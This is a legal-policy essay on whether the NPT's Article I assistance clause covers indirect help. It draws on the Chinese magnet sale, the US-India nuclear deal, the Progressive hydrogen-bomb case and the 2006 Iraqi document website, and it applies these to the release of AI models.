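The rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Courts and governments generally treat the articles as a statement of customary law, which binds all states, even though they are not a treaty. The articles came after the magnet sale, but they mostly restate older rules.

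Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include ministries, courts, the armed forces and individual officials, however junior, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a mid-level Chinese official approved the magnet sale, as Deutch thought likely, China would be responsible for that approval even if senior leaders didn't know about it. Washington's test was therefore much more lenient towards China than the test in international law.

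The China National Nuclear Corporation might itself have been a state organ. Beijing created it in 1988 from the former nuclear ministry and kept it directly under the cabinet. But whether a body is a state organ depends mainly on its status in its own country's law, and the corporation was formally a business. A court can disregard that status only if the body depends completely on the state, which is hard to prove.

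A state is also responsible for a body that is not one of its organs when that body exercises public authority the law has given it. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company polices its trains, but not for how it sells tickets. Selling magnets looks more like selling tickets, but if Beijing had let the corporation decide which nuclear exports to allow, its decision to allow this one would count as an act of the state.

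China would also be responsible if it had instructed, directed or controlled the sale. Owning the company is not enough, because the Commission presumes that a state-owned company is separate from the state unless the state uses its ownership or control to bring about a particular result.

The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to plan some of their operations. The Court held that this support did not make the rebels' crimes American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. In the magnet case, this test would require evidence that the Chinese government controlled the sale itself, not just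 the corporation's budget or senior appointments.

But the Court did hold the United States responsible for what its own officials had done. They had armed and trained the rebels, and had written and distributed a manual that encouraged violations of the laws of war. This distinction matters for Article I because the article prohibits the assistance itself. If a ministry licenses an export to a weapons laboratory, the licence is the state's own act, so the company's conduct need not be attributed to the state. The same would be true if a government paid for or ordered the release of an AI model.

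Finally, a state can become responsible for someone's conduct by later adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was not at first responsible for the seizure itself. It became responsible for the continuing occupation once its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. The Commission requires a state to acknowledge the conduct and make it its own, so general approval is not enough. Li's remark about peaceful cooperation does not meet this standard, and China would not even confirm that the sale had happened.

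The best case against China is therefore that an official approved the sale or that the corporation was an organ of the state. Proving either would make a test of knowing assistance fairly easy to meet, because the seller must have had a good idea of what Khan's laboratory did. A privately owned company would be harder to connect to the state than this corporation was.

### Why complicity does not fill the gap

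Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state to do wrong, if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrong, but the article itself mentions only knowledge. Lawyers still disagree about which standard applies.

The disagreement does not matter for the magnet sale, because the rule does not fit the case. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so building a bomb did not breach the treaty, and there was no breach for China to have assisted. Even if the buyer had been a treaty member violating Article II, the second condition would be a problem, because Article II does not bind China, which may possess nuclear weapons under the NPT.

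The same obstacle would arise for the other four nuclear-weapon states. They are still bound by the matching promise in Article I, whose assistance clause makes help unlawful whether or not the recipient is breaking any rule of its own, so the general rule on complicity adds nothing to their obligations.

### A duty to refrain or a duty to prevent

If no Chinese official approved the sale and the corporation acted on its own, China did not break Article I unless the article also requires governments to stop others from helping. Such a duty usually requires due diligence, meaning that the state must take reasonable steps but need not succeed.

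The International Court's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* shows that a state can breach a duty to prevent an act even when the act is not attributable to it. The Court found that the Bosnian Serb forces who massacred more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995 were neither organs of Serbia nor under its effective control. It also found that Serbia was not an accomplice to genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew genocide was about to take place when they supplied aid. The Court still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide.

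According to the Court, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, and a state with more influence over the people involved is expected to do more. A state cannot defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, but it is responsible only if the genocide happens.

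If Article I contained a similar duty, China would probably have breached it. The government owned the corporation and could have stopped the shipments. It had also long dealt with Pakistan's nuclear programme and had not yet issued export rules for dual-use nuclear goods.

However, the Genocide Convention expressly requires its members to prevent genocide, while Article I has no such wording. The Court also warned that it was not setting a general rule for other treaties. In the same case, it read an unwritten duty into the Convention, reasoning that states that must prevent genocide must also not commit it. The reverse inference is much weaker, because a promise not to do something does not normally include a promise to stop others from doing it.

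The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the narrower view. It copies the phrase "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" from the NPT, but a separate article requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory. This suggests that the drafters did not think the copied phrase covered private conduct. The comparison is imperfect because the separate article is about making weapons at home, not supplying them abroad. The superpowers' refusal of Egypt's 1967 amendment on private companies is more direct evidence.

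Supporters of a duty to prevent can reply that the Soviet delegate rejected the amendment as unnecessary, not undesirable. They can also argue that the promise would mean little if a government could let its companies equip a bomb programme and say that it had given no help itself. The International Court held in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. But this principle cannot establish the duty by itself, because supporters would first have to show that a private sale violates another state's rights.

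American statements offer some support, but they are inconsistent. *How to Strengthen the NPT* (Sanders, 2005), an article by a US ambassador, argued that nuclear-weapon states "should" have effective export controls to ensure that they comply with Article I. Two months later Ford told the review conference that they "must". The State Department's compliance report that year said only that such controls help to fulfil the obligation. The same report was firmer about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a clause very similar to Article I. It read that clause as requiring due diligence in trade, so that a member should not supply anyone it reasonably suspects of seeking chemical weapons. That reading may not carry over to Article I, because the convention forbids help to "anyone" and another of its articles expressly requires members to control private persons.

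The wording and drafting record of Article I favour a duty to refrain, but this duty can still cover some failures to act. If a government knows that a company it controls is supplying a weapons programme and lets the shipments continue, it is reasonable to say that the government is assisting the programme. It is much less natural to say this of a government that was careless and did not know. On this view, Article I prohibits knowing toleration but does not require a state to have a complete system of export controls.

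### What Resolution 1540 adds and leaves out

The Security Council dealt with private suppliers more directly in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. Two months earlier, A.Q. Khan, whose laboratory had bought the Chinese magnets, had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya and Iran, among others. Unlike Article I, the resolution binds every UN member, including India, Israel and Pakistan.

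The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against such efforts. States must also control exports of related materials, equipment and technology, check who will use them, and punish violations. They have these duties whether or not a company's actions can be attributed to them. If the resolution had been in force in 1995, China could have breached it by having no effective controls on dual-use nuclear goods, even if no official knew about the magnet sale.

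The resolution gives each government much discretion. It requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining either word, and it has no control list of its own. "Related materials" are items that could be used for these weapons and are covered by relevant treaties or supplier arrangements, or are on a country's own control list. A useful item that nobody has listed, such as a magnet or a piece of software, can therefore fall outside the definition. The Council set up a committee to monitor how states carry out the resolution, but the committee relies mainly on their own reports and cannot punish them.

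The resolution's ban on supporting non-state actors also does not apply when one government helps another. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a government weapons laboratory is not one. A sale to such a laboratory falls under the export-control rules instead, and Article I remains the more direct prohibition when the seller's government is one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

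The resolution also provides that none of its obligations may be interpreted so as to alter rights and duties under the NPT, so it can't by itself add a duty of prevention to Article I. The Council's decision to impose export controls is only slight evidence that the five had not already promised such controls under the NPT, because the Council was legislating for all states and all three kinds of weapon, and most of those states were never bound by Article I.

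## The US-India nuclear agreement: whether general help is assistance

In July 2005 the United States offered India fuel and reactors for civilian power stations under IAEA inspection, which looked much more innocent than the Chinese company's sale of magnets to a weapons laboratory. Critics said that the deal would break Article I too. They expected American uranium to free India's own uranium for bombs, not to end up in the bombs itself.

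### What the two governments agreed

*Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* (Warburg 2012) recounts that the United States sent India 21 tons of heavy water in 1956, that Canada provided reactor technology, and that India used this civilian help to develop the device it tested in 1974. The United States responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, and stopped its own nuclear exports to India after 1980. From 1992 the group required any buyer other than the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India, which the treaty classes as a non-nuclear-weapon state, refused in order to protect its weapons programme and lost nearly all access to the world uranium market.

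President George W. Bush wanted India as an ally and a counterweight to China. In a joint statement with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh on 18 July 2005, he promised to work for "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and to open the civilian ones to inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* sets out the plan the two governments agreed in March 2006. Inspectors would cover 14 of India's 22 power reactors, including six they already covered. The other eight stayed outside inspection, along with India's enrichment plants and nearly all its plants for reprocessing spent fuel. India also refused to stop making fissile material for weapons.

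### The argument from freed-up uranium

Sokolski, who opposed the agreement, quantified the critics' argument in National Review in June 2006. India produced about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, just enough to run its existing heavy-water power reactors. Its military facilities needed another 150 tonnes a year, which India drew from a stockpile he expected to run out within a year. India would then need 450 tonnes a year but produce only 300, so it would have to mine more, generate less electricity or make less material for weapons.

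With imported fuel, India would not have to make that choice. If imports replaced half of the fuel those power reactors used, 150 tonnes of Indian uranium would become available each year, which is the amount the military facilities needed. Inspectors could account for all the imported fuel and find nothing wrong.

This works only where imports replace Indian uranium. Fuel for a new foreign-built reactor that India could not otherwise have run frees no Indian uranium. But the eight power reactors that India newly agreed to open to inspection had depended on Indian uranium and could now run on imports.

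Other experts had reached similar conclusions. In 2006, a panel quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that competition from power reactors was holding back India's production of plutonium for weapons. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) noted a concern that the separation plan might let India rapidly expand its production of weapons material.

In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, wrote in The Times of India that the country should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapon-grade plutonium production". He did not speak for the Indian government, but after his article American officials could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen that fuel imports could free Indian uranium for weapons.

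Two letters to Congress turned the argument into a legal charge. *A Deeply Flawed India Deal* (Dutto, 2006) summarises the first, which six experts and former officials sent on 14 February 2006. They wrote that trade with India would directly assist its weapons programme and so violate Article I. At a minimum, they wanted India to stop making fissile material for weapons and to accept permanent inspection of a broad list of civilian facilities.

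Rediff's *N-deal violates article of NPT* (2006) quotes the second letter, from June, whose signatories included Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They pointed out that India itself had described its civilian and military programmes as "inextricably" linked, so helping one meant helping the other. They complained that the State Department was reading the treaty "so narrowly as to render it meaningless".

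The June signatories also relied on the verb "encourage", arguing that the United States would encourage India to keep making nuclear weapons by accepting them as legitimate. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice denied any wish to legitimise the programme. The charge of encouragement is weaker than the one about uranium, because India had built and tested weapons despite American opposition, and it is hard to show that American approval changed its plans.

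### Tellis's reply

Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave the fullest answer to the critics. He was not neutral. Warburg lists him among the State Department officials who in 2001 outlined the benefits of an alliance with a nuclear-armed India.

Tellis argued in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India had reserves of about 78,000 tonnes. Even if it used its eight uninspected power reactors partly to make weapons material, all its reactors would need only 26,381 to 35,690 tonnes over their remaining lives, less than half the reserves. Using the reactors this way would yield enough plutonium for more than 2,000 additional weapons. Tellis added that India was in no hurry to build an arsenal of that size, since it was already producing far less plutonium for weapons than it could.

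Sokolski replied that these reserves were still in the ground. The ore was poor, new mines drew fierce environmental protests, and Indian uranium cost about five times the world market price. At 300 tonnes a year, India would need 260 years to extract all 78,000 tonnes. Tellis accepted that India had a shortage, but he blamed its mines and mills, which it was already upgrading, and expected the shortage to pass.

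Both could be right. Imports might not raise the number of weapons India could eventually build, but they could let it build some of them sooner. Article I does not distinguish between the two effects, and much outside help only saves time. Pakistan, for instance, could probably have made its own magnets. If the shortage was real, Tellis's figures do not rule out assistance, but they suggest that the assistance was modest and would have lasted only until the new mines opened.

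His legal objection was stronger. Dutto (2006), in *New Report Addresses Critiques of U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes him as saying that the critics' reading would forbid treaty members "any economic intercourse" with India. All trade makes a country richer, and India could spend some of the gains on weapons. The nuclear-weapon states have traded with India, Israel and Pakistan for decades, so they cannot have agreed to a treaty that forbids all such trade.

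This defeats the claim that freeing up any resource counts as assistance, but it does not show that uranium is like any other import. Uranium has far fewer uses than money, and the weapons programme was apparently short of it. Suppliers had also withheld it from India because India would not open all its facilities to inspection. Critics could therefore argue more narrowly that a benefit counts as assistance if it relieves a known shortage in a weapons programme that the recipient could not easily have relieved another way. The treaty contains no such test, but without some such limit the phrase "in any way" would cover almost everything.

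### What Washington and the supplier states decided

Defenders of the agreement argued that a nuclear-weapon state may supply inspected facilities in a country that keeps other facilities closed to inspectors. The treaty's text gives them some support, because Article III requires inspection of the material supplied and nothing in the treaty expressly prohibits nuclear trade with non-members. Past practice also supports them, since France, China and Russia had each supplied fuel for India's American-built reactors at Tarapur after the United States stopped.

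On the other side, Gormley and Scheinman's *Implications of Proposed India-U.S. Civil Nuclear Cooperation* cites a decision that the treaty's members made in 1995 and reaffirmed in 2000. That decision made inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities a "necessary precondition" for new supply arrangements. But it set a condition for trade and did not declare that a sale without such inspection would break Article I.

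In September 2008 the Bush administration sent Congress a formal assessment of the agreement. The administration found no evidence that India planned to put more domestic uranium into weapons as a result of the agreement, and concluded that India could expand its arsenal from its own resources anyway. It also argued that the newly inspected reactors would no longer be available for making weapons material.

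The Congressional Research Service judged that none of this refuted the critics' main point, that imports would leave more Indian uranium available for weapons. It also called India's intentions irrelevant to whether the United States had complied with Article I. This second claim goes too far, because if a breach requires the supplier to know that its help will go towards a weapon, the buyer's intentions are a large part of what the supplier must know.

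Congress had already been more cautious than the administration. The *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* provided that nothing in it authorised cooperation that would "in any way assist, encourage, or induce" India to make nuclear weapons. The wording came from an amendment by Representative Royce, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

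The act also required the president to report every year on whether American cooperation was assisting India's weapons programme. It listed several possible routes, including the supply of fuel "in such a manner as to facilitate the increased production" of weapons-usable material in uninspected plants. American lawmakers therefore thought that freeing up uranium could count as assistance. Each report had to estimate how much uranium India had mined and how much had probably gone to weapons, and analyse whether imports had affected the rate at which India made them. Obama sent one such report in July 2009 and supplied the classified information separately (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, 2009).

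In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members then included all five nuclear-weapon states, exempted India from the rule on full inspection. Several governments wanted the text to say that supply would end if India tested another weapon, but the final version does not explicitly say so. Each government could now decide for itself what to sell to India. A French company later supplied 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russia reportedly signed a fuel contract too.

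The exemption shows that the main suppliers were willing to tolerate an indirect benefit to a weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about what Article I means, because the group is a voluntary arrangement that includes about a quarter of the treaty's members, and it changed its own export guidelines, not the NPT.

Only the US government made a formal finding on whether the agreement was consistent with the assistance clause. The law approving the agreement required the president to certify that it was, and Bush did so on 20 October 2008 in the White House's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State* (2008). The justification sent with the certification did not explain his reasoning, and no international body examined the question. The certification has little value as a precedent because it came from the government whose own conduct was at issue.

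### Help that is foreseeable but unintended

The agreement was plainly lawful on the narrowest reading of the assistance clause, because the United States wanted an ally and reactor sales, not a larger Indian arsenal. On the widest reading, the United States violated the treaty if the imports contributed to even one additional weapon, and much of its ordinary trade probably violated it too.

The knowledge test gives a less certain answer. American officials knew that India would go on making weapons and that importing fuel could free its own uranium for them. They did not know that India would use the uranium for weapons, and all the fuel they proposed to sell was meant to stay under inspection. Sokolski tried to address this by reading "in any way" as "directly or indirectly", but the treaty uses the second phrase only in the ban on transfer. The assistance clause may well cover indirect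 help too, but it does not specify how indirect the help can be, and the dispute over India did not settle the matter.

### From uranium to AI models

Suppose a new AI model makes every engineer in a country 20% more productive. The power companies then need fewer engineers, and the government moves some of them to its weapons programme, much as imported reactor fuel would free domestic uranium for weapons. The Indian case favours the country that allowed the model's release, because governments that accepted the sale of uranium to a country short of it are unlikely to treat a general rise in productivity as assistance. Personal computers, engineering textbooks and foreign universities have had the same general effect, and the nuclear-weapon states have provided all three to other countries.

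But the weapons engineers can also use the model themselves, whereas the imported uranium was supposed to stay in civilian reactors. In this respect a model is more like the technical advice that might have come with the fuel. The Congressional Research Service warned that inspections track nuclear material but do not stop know-how from passing between the civilian and military sectors. If American experts helped India run an inspected reactor better, Indian engineers could apply what they learned to a similar, uninspected reactor. Some Indian commentators replied that the United States had little technology to offer.

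Tellis's objection is weaker against this concern. He was answering an argument about resources that trade frees elsewhere in the economy, whereas an engineer who uses a model on a weapons problem gets direct help with it. That help may still be too slight to count as assistance, or the supplier may not have known about it. A model that is unusually good at the physics and engineering a weapons programme needs is also harder to compare with ordinary trade than one that mainly writes emails and business software.

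Uranium also differs from AI models in how much the supplier can know and control. Washington was dealing with one government, which openly had nuclear weapons. It could count the tonnes it sold, compare them with India's own production and estimate the effect on the arsenal, as Congress required. The agreement also let it end cooperation and demand its material back. No one can make such measurements for an open-weight model or recall it after release. A hosted model is closer to fuel in these respects, although its provider may not know who is really behind an account.

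This makes it harder to prove that a government knew a release would help a particular weapons programme. But that government also cannot use Washington's best defence, which was that inspectors would monitor the fuel.

It also matters whether the recipient could get the same help elsewhere. India had few other sources of uranium, so American support for lifting the restrictions made a large difference. If several equally capable models are already free to download, one more adds very little. But a model well ahead of its rivals could relieve a real shortage of expertise in a weapons programme, and its developer's government could not settle the question by saying that the programme would have succeeded eventually without it. Critics of the India agreement objected that imports would speed up India's programme, even though India had enough uranium in the ground to succeed eventually.

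## Publishing to the whole world before AI: the 1979 hydrogen-bomb article and the 2006 Iraqi archive

The Chinese company sold its magnets to one laboratory, and the US government offered reactor fuel to one government. A magazine article or a website has no particular recipient, because anyone can read it, including the staff of a weapons programme. The US government faced this problem twice, long before AI. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and in 2006 it put captured Iraqi papers on nuclear weapons online itself.

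### The article and the injunction

The Progressive was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force captain, for an article on government secrecy. Morland had taken only a few science courses at university. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that he spent about six months reading, questioning officials and scientists, and touring weapons plants with the permission of the Department of Energy, which runs the American warhead programme. He then wrote an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. The editors wanted to print it to show that secrecy kept the public ignorant but did not stop other countries from getting the bomb. DeVolpi and his three co-authors are not neutral, because they had reviewed a draft for the magazine and later gave evidence against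 the government's position.

On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The Department answered that publication would violate the Atomic Energy Act. It objected to about a fifth of the text and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee temporarily barred them from publishing. On 26 March he replaced that order with a preliminary injunction.

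The act's category of Restricted Data includes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it (quoted in Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The definition does not require the data to come from the government. The government's lawyers therefore argued that such information is "classified at birth", and that a private citizen who worked it out without access to any secrets could still be forbidden to publish it.

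Unlike Article I, the act also distinguishes between states of mind. In 1979, a person who disclosed Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or to help a foreign nation faced up to life in prison. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way faced up to ten years. The editors swore that they had no such reason. The government replied that its officials' warnings had given them one, and Warren found that they did have such a reason. If Article I worked the same way, a government that had received a clear warning about a publication could not easily claim ignorance.

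### What the witnesses said about the harm

Both sides argued mainly through affidavits. The government's came from the secretaries of state, defense and energy, the heads of the two weapons laboratories and several physicists. The magazine printed excerpts that May as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, wrote that the article had technical errors but correctly described the essentials, which were not in the public literature. Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist and government consultant, said that a country would normally have to spend much time and money to learn what the article would give it for free. According to another government affidavit, the existing hydrogen-bomb powers had taken between two and nine years to get from their first atomic explosion to a hydrogen bomb.

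The defence's physicists replied that the article had few secrets to reveal. Theodore Postol, one of DeVolpi's co-authors, swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a diagram in an encyclopaedia, "not within years, but within hours". DeVolpi and colleagues report that seven other physicists filed nearly identical statements. Most of the defence's witnesses had never seen a real design, so they could show that the article was plausible but not that it was harmless. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, was an exception, and he called Rosengren's affidavit misleading and partly wrong.

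Some of the magazine's sympathisers were less sure. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the article fell far short of what a country would need to build the weapon but could shorten the time needed. DeVolpi and his co-authors admit that the draft contained a couple of ideas that had not occurred to them, although none of them had ever tried to work out the design. They thought a qualified research team would certainly have had the same ideas, and that a country starting from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

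At the first hearing, Warren had said that he would think hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator. On 26 March he accepted that the weapon can't be built in a basement and requires a large, sophisticated industry, but he found that the article could "allow a medium size nation to move faster" by sparing it some blind alleys. He was not persuaded that the article was harmless just because other countries would succeed eventually, since the time it saved them could be very important. Critics of the India agreement later made much the same argument about uranium.

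Warren also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. The NPT recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states, so any country the article could help was a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. A country needs a working atomic bomb before it can attempt a hydrogen bomb, so very few countries could have used the article soon. The most obvious was India, which had tested a device five years earlier. Anyone could buy the magazine, but American officials could have listed the few programmes that stood to gain from it. A government that allows a worldwide publication may therefore know quite well whom it could help, even if it can't tell who will read it.

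### Article I in the government's case

The government's lawyers quoted the assistance clause in their brief as one reason for thinking that publication would do irreparable harm. One affidavit also warned that the spread of hydrogen bombs would be "contrary to the non-proliferation policy of the United States", including the policy adopted in the NPT.

Charles Van Doren, an assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, probably wrote that sentence. His signature appears beside it in the excerpts, but the online text prints the sentences out of order, so the attribution is not certain. Van Doren did file an affidavit, and according to the Arms Control Association he had worked on the NPT. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supported the magazine, listed his affidavit among several it considered unsupported or speculative.

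Nuclear-weapon states very rarely use Article I to argue against a publication. Taken at face value, the brief implies that information alone can be assistance, even if the publisher has chosen no recipient. It also suggests that the American government would have been at fault if it had let a private magazine publish. That goes well beyond what American diplomats said in 1967, when they rejected Egypt's proposal to make governments responsible for private parties.

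But the brief is weak evidence for such a duty. The lawyers did not argue that the United States would break the treaty if the court refused the injunction, and the affidavit referred to policy, not obligation. Warren did not rely on the treaty. He based his decision on the Atomic Energy Act and a narrow exception to the constitutional protection of the press, which he compared to a wartime ban on publishing troop movements.

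There is another reason to doubt that Article I obliges governments to censor. If it required the United States to stop private authors from publishing weapons information, the country promised in 1968 to do something its own courts might forbid, and it could not use its constitution as an excuse for breaking the treaty. The Senate would hardly have agreed to that without a debate. The brief is better evidence for the narrower point that American officials thought published information could be a kind of help the treaty is meant to prevent.

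### Whether assembled public facts can be a secret

Morland said he had found everything in public sources or worked it out from them. The government answered that this did not matter if readers could learn something from the finished article that they could not learn from the scattered sources. Warren largely agreed. He found that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature, and that even the parts already in print had taken skill to recognise and put together. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Most people who saw the photograph could not have done the calculation.

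The defence relied on an older ruling by Judge Learned Hand under the Espionage Act, the American law against spying. Hand had held that once information is public, a foreign government gains no advantage in the law's sense from someone "condensing and rearranging it". This is too strong as a description of how people work, because choosing the right sources and discarding the wrong ones takes time, which is why governments pay analysts to do it. But a weapons programme already employs physicists who can do this work, so a summary saves it much less time than it would save an ordinary reader. Morland's lack of training also helps the defence, because if an amateur could do it in six months, a national laboratory could presumably do it faster.

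In affidavits that the government kept secret at the time, Rosengren and another expert charged that Morland must have had a great deal of help from someone with access to classified designs. If so, the article was partly a leak and shows less about what people can deduce from public facts. Morland denied the charge. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the government's analysis and found nothing to justify it, and the government never prosecuted anyone for leaking to Morland.

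DeVolpi and his co-authors stress that a foreign programme would also have wanted confirmation. Several possible designs were already in print, and a reader had no way to tell which was right. They argue that without official verification, Morland's version was of almost no use to another country. The government supplied that verification by suing, and it admitted in a memorandum to the court that the lawsuit itself confirmed that the article was essentially correct. The government's reaction may have been the most useful information to come out of the affair.

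An AI model can do the kind of reading that took Morland six months, and can repeat it for every user who asks. On Warren's view, though not on Hand's, the resulting answer could be a secret even if every fact behind it were public. For Article I, whether the answer counts as secret matters less than the uplift it provides, which depends on who is asking and whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The Department of Energy could read Morland's article before it appeared, but a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. Setting aside any argument that the model's weights are themselves Restricted Data, officials would have to judge the model by testing it.

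### How the case collapsed

The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, the defence discovered that the government had declassified some of its own weapons reports by mistake and had left them open to the public for years. Warren still refused to lift the injunction, ruling that an official error did not put the reports in the public domain. By the time the appeal judges heard the case in mid-September, the government had begun to argue that the constitutional protection of free speech does not cover technical information.

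A letter from Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then ended the case. He had sent a senator a design he had pieced together without seeing Morland's article. The Department of Energy classified the letter and obtained a court order against a student newspaper that planned to print it. A small newspaper in Madison printed it anyway on 16 September. The next day the government dropped its case against The Progressive, saying that the letter had already made the secret public. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. A year after the letter appeared, the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone.

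DeVolpi and colleagues regard the letter as a convenient way out for a government that was about to lose. They may be right, but the stated reason is also worth taking seriously. The government had predicted in March that the article would do grave and irreparable harm, but in September it accepted that there was no point in suppressing one account when another was in print. On that view, the harm a publication does depends on what is already available, and the same should be true of assistance under Article I. No appeal court ever decided whether private work can be secret from birth.

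### The Iraqi archive

In March 2006 the US government opened a website to publish documents from the 48,000 boxes that American forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress hoped that members of the public would find evidence in them that Saddam Hussein had restarted his weapons programmes. The director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, resisted the idea, but President George W. Bush approved it. The fullest account is a New York Times report by William Broad, which the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center's digest, the *CPC Outreach Journal* (2006), reprinted on 3 November.

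The site held many thousands of documents, including poetry and instructions for repairing parachutes. A notice on the site said that the government had not determined whether the documents were authentic or accurate. One of Negroponte's officials told Congress that the policy was to be "biased towards release if at all possible". Linguists gave every Arabic document at least a quick review. But the nuclear papers that caused the trouble included reports that Iraq had written for UN inspectors, some of them in English, and it is unclear who checked those reports before they went online.

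The first warning came in April, when Demetrius Perricos, the acting head of the UN commission that had searched Iraq for unconventional arms, objected to a document on nerve agents. The document soon disappeared from the site. In June he told the Security Council about the episode and thanked the Americans for their cooperation.

On 12 September, the site posted a paper on Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and eight days later it posted a longer one. In all, it published roughly a dozen documents that worried nuclear experts. By early October, UN inspectors in New York and Vienna were discussing what to do. *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006) reports that scientists at an American weapons laboratory also complained about two weeks before the site closed. Officials quickly removed two documents and left the site running.

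Diplomats said that Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's head of inspections, raised the matter privately with the American ambassador to the agency in the last week of October. IAEA officials feared that the papers could help states such as Iran. But the ambassador's spokesman denied that anyone from the agency had approached the mission. Cornwell (2006), in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website*, also listed a complaint from the agency among those made before the shutdown. The government took the whole archive offline on the evening of 2 November, after The New York Times asked about the complaints.

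Experts disagreed about the danger. Kidder, who had testified for the magazine in 1979, now said that some of the material would help countries that wanted nuclear weapons and should have stayed secret. He was not inclined to exaggerate such dangers, so his opinion carries more weight than that of a career classification officer. An American intelligence official said the papers showed where the Iraqis had failed and how others could avoid the same failures. The official thought the papers could help a state with a serious programme, but probably not terrorists.

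Aftergood (2006), in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, was more sceptical. He was a specialist in government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, and he pointed out that the documents had passed an official review. He added that newspapers had been reporting for decades, including during the Progressive case, that the bomb's secret had got out, although the basics had long been public. He was right about the basics, but Kidder and the intelligence official were talking about more specific information. Neither claimed to know that any programme had used that information.

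### What the United States knew

The 2006 case does not require the rules on attribution that made the magnet sale so hard to judge, because a government office posted the documents. The US government could also remove a file whenever it liked, without having to persuade a court or a publisher as it had in 1979. Yet it took more than seven weeks to take down the first of the nuclear papers it had published, compared with ten days to block Morland's article, before any copies were on sale.

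The difference seems to come mainly from who examined the material. The magazine had sent its article to weapons experts and told them what it contained. The people who ran the archive were searching an enormous collection for something else, and had no particular reason to notice a danger that only a weapons specialist would recognise.

This looks like carelessness, which would not breach Article I if the clause covers only knowing assistance, but parts of the American government knew a good deal about these papers. According to the report reprinted by the USAF Counterproliferation Center, some of them were identical to documents that Iraq had submitted to the UN in late 2002. Editors had consulted the United States and other nuclear-weapon states and cut the sensitive passages before those documents went to the Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council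 that the cuts followed the principle that "proliferation-sensitive information should not be released". An American website published the uncut versions less than four years later.

Whether the United States "knew" therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. The officials who helped with the cuts in 2002 were probably not the ones who ran the website. International law treats the acts of both groups as acts of the United States, but it is less clear that one office's knowledge can be combined with another office's act. A good reason to combine them is that a government could otherwise avoid knowing what it published by keeping its experts away from its publishers.

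The case against the US government is strongest for the last two weeks of October. By then, its own weapons scientists had complained, officials had removed two documents in response, and the earlier trouble over nerve agents had shown that the review could fail. Yet the other nuclear papers stayed online. A critic could reasonably call this knowing assistance to any weapons programme with internet access. The government could best reply that it knew the papers were sensitive but not that any programme would use them, and that it needed time to check thousands of files. But two weeks was a long time to leave the papers online, since the government could have closed the site first and checked the files afterwards, as it eventually did.

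On another reading of the clause, only deliberate help counts, and the United States did not breach it because it published the papers to find evidence against Saddam Hussein. If any actual help counts, the United States breached the clause only if a weapons programme downloaded the papers and learned something from them. Nobody has shown that one did, but taking the site down did not rule it out, because visitors had already saved copies.

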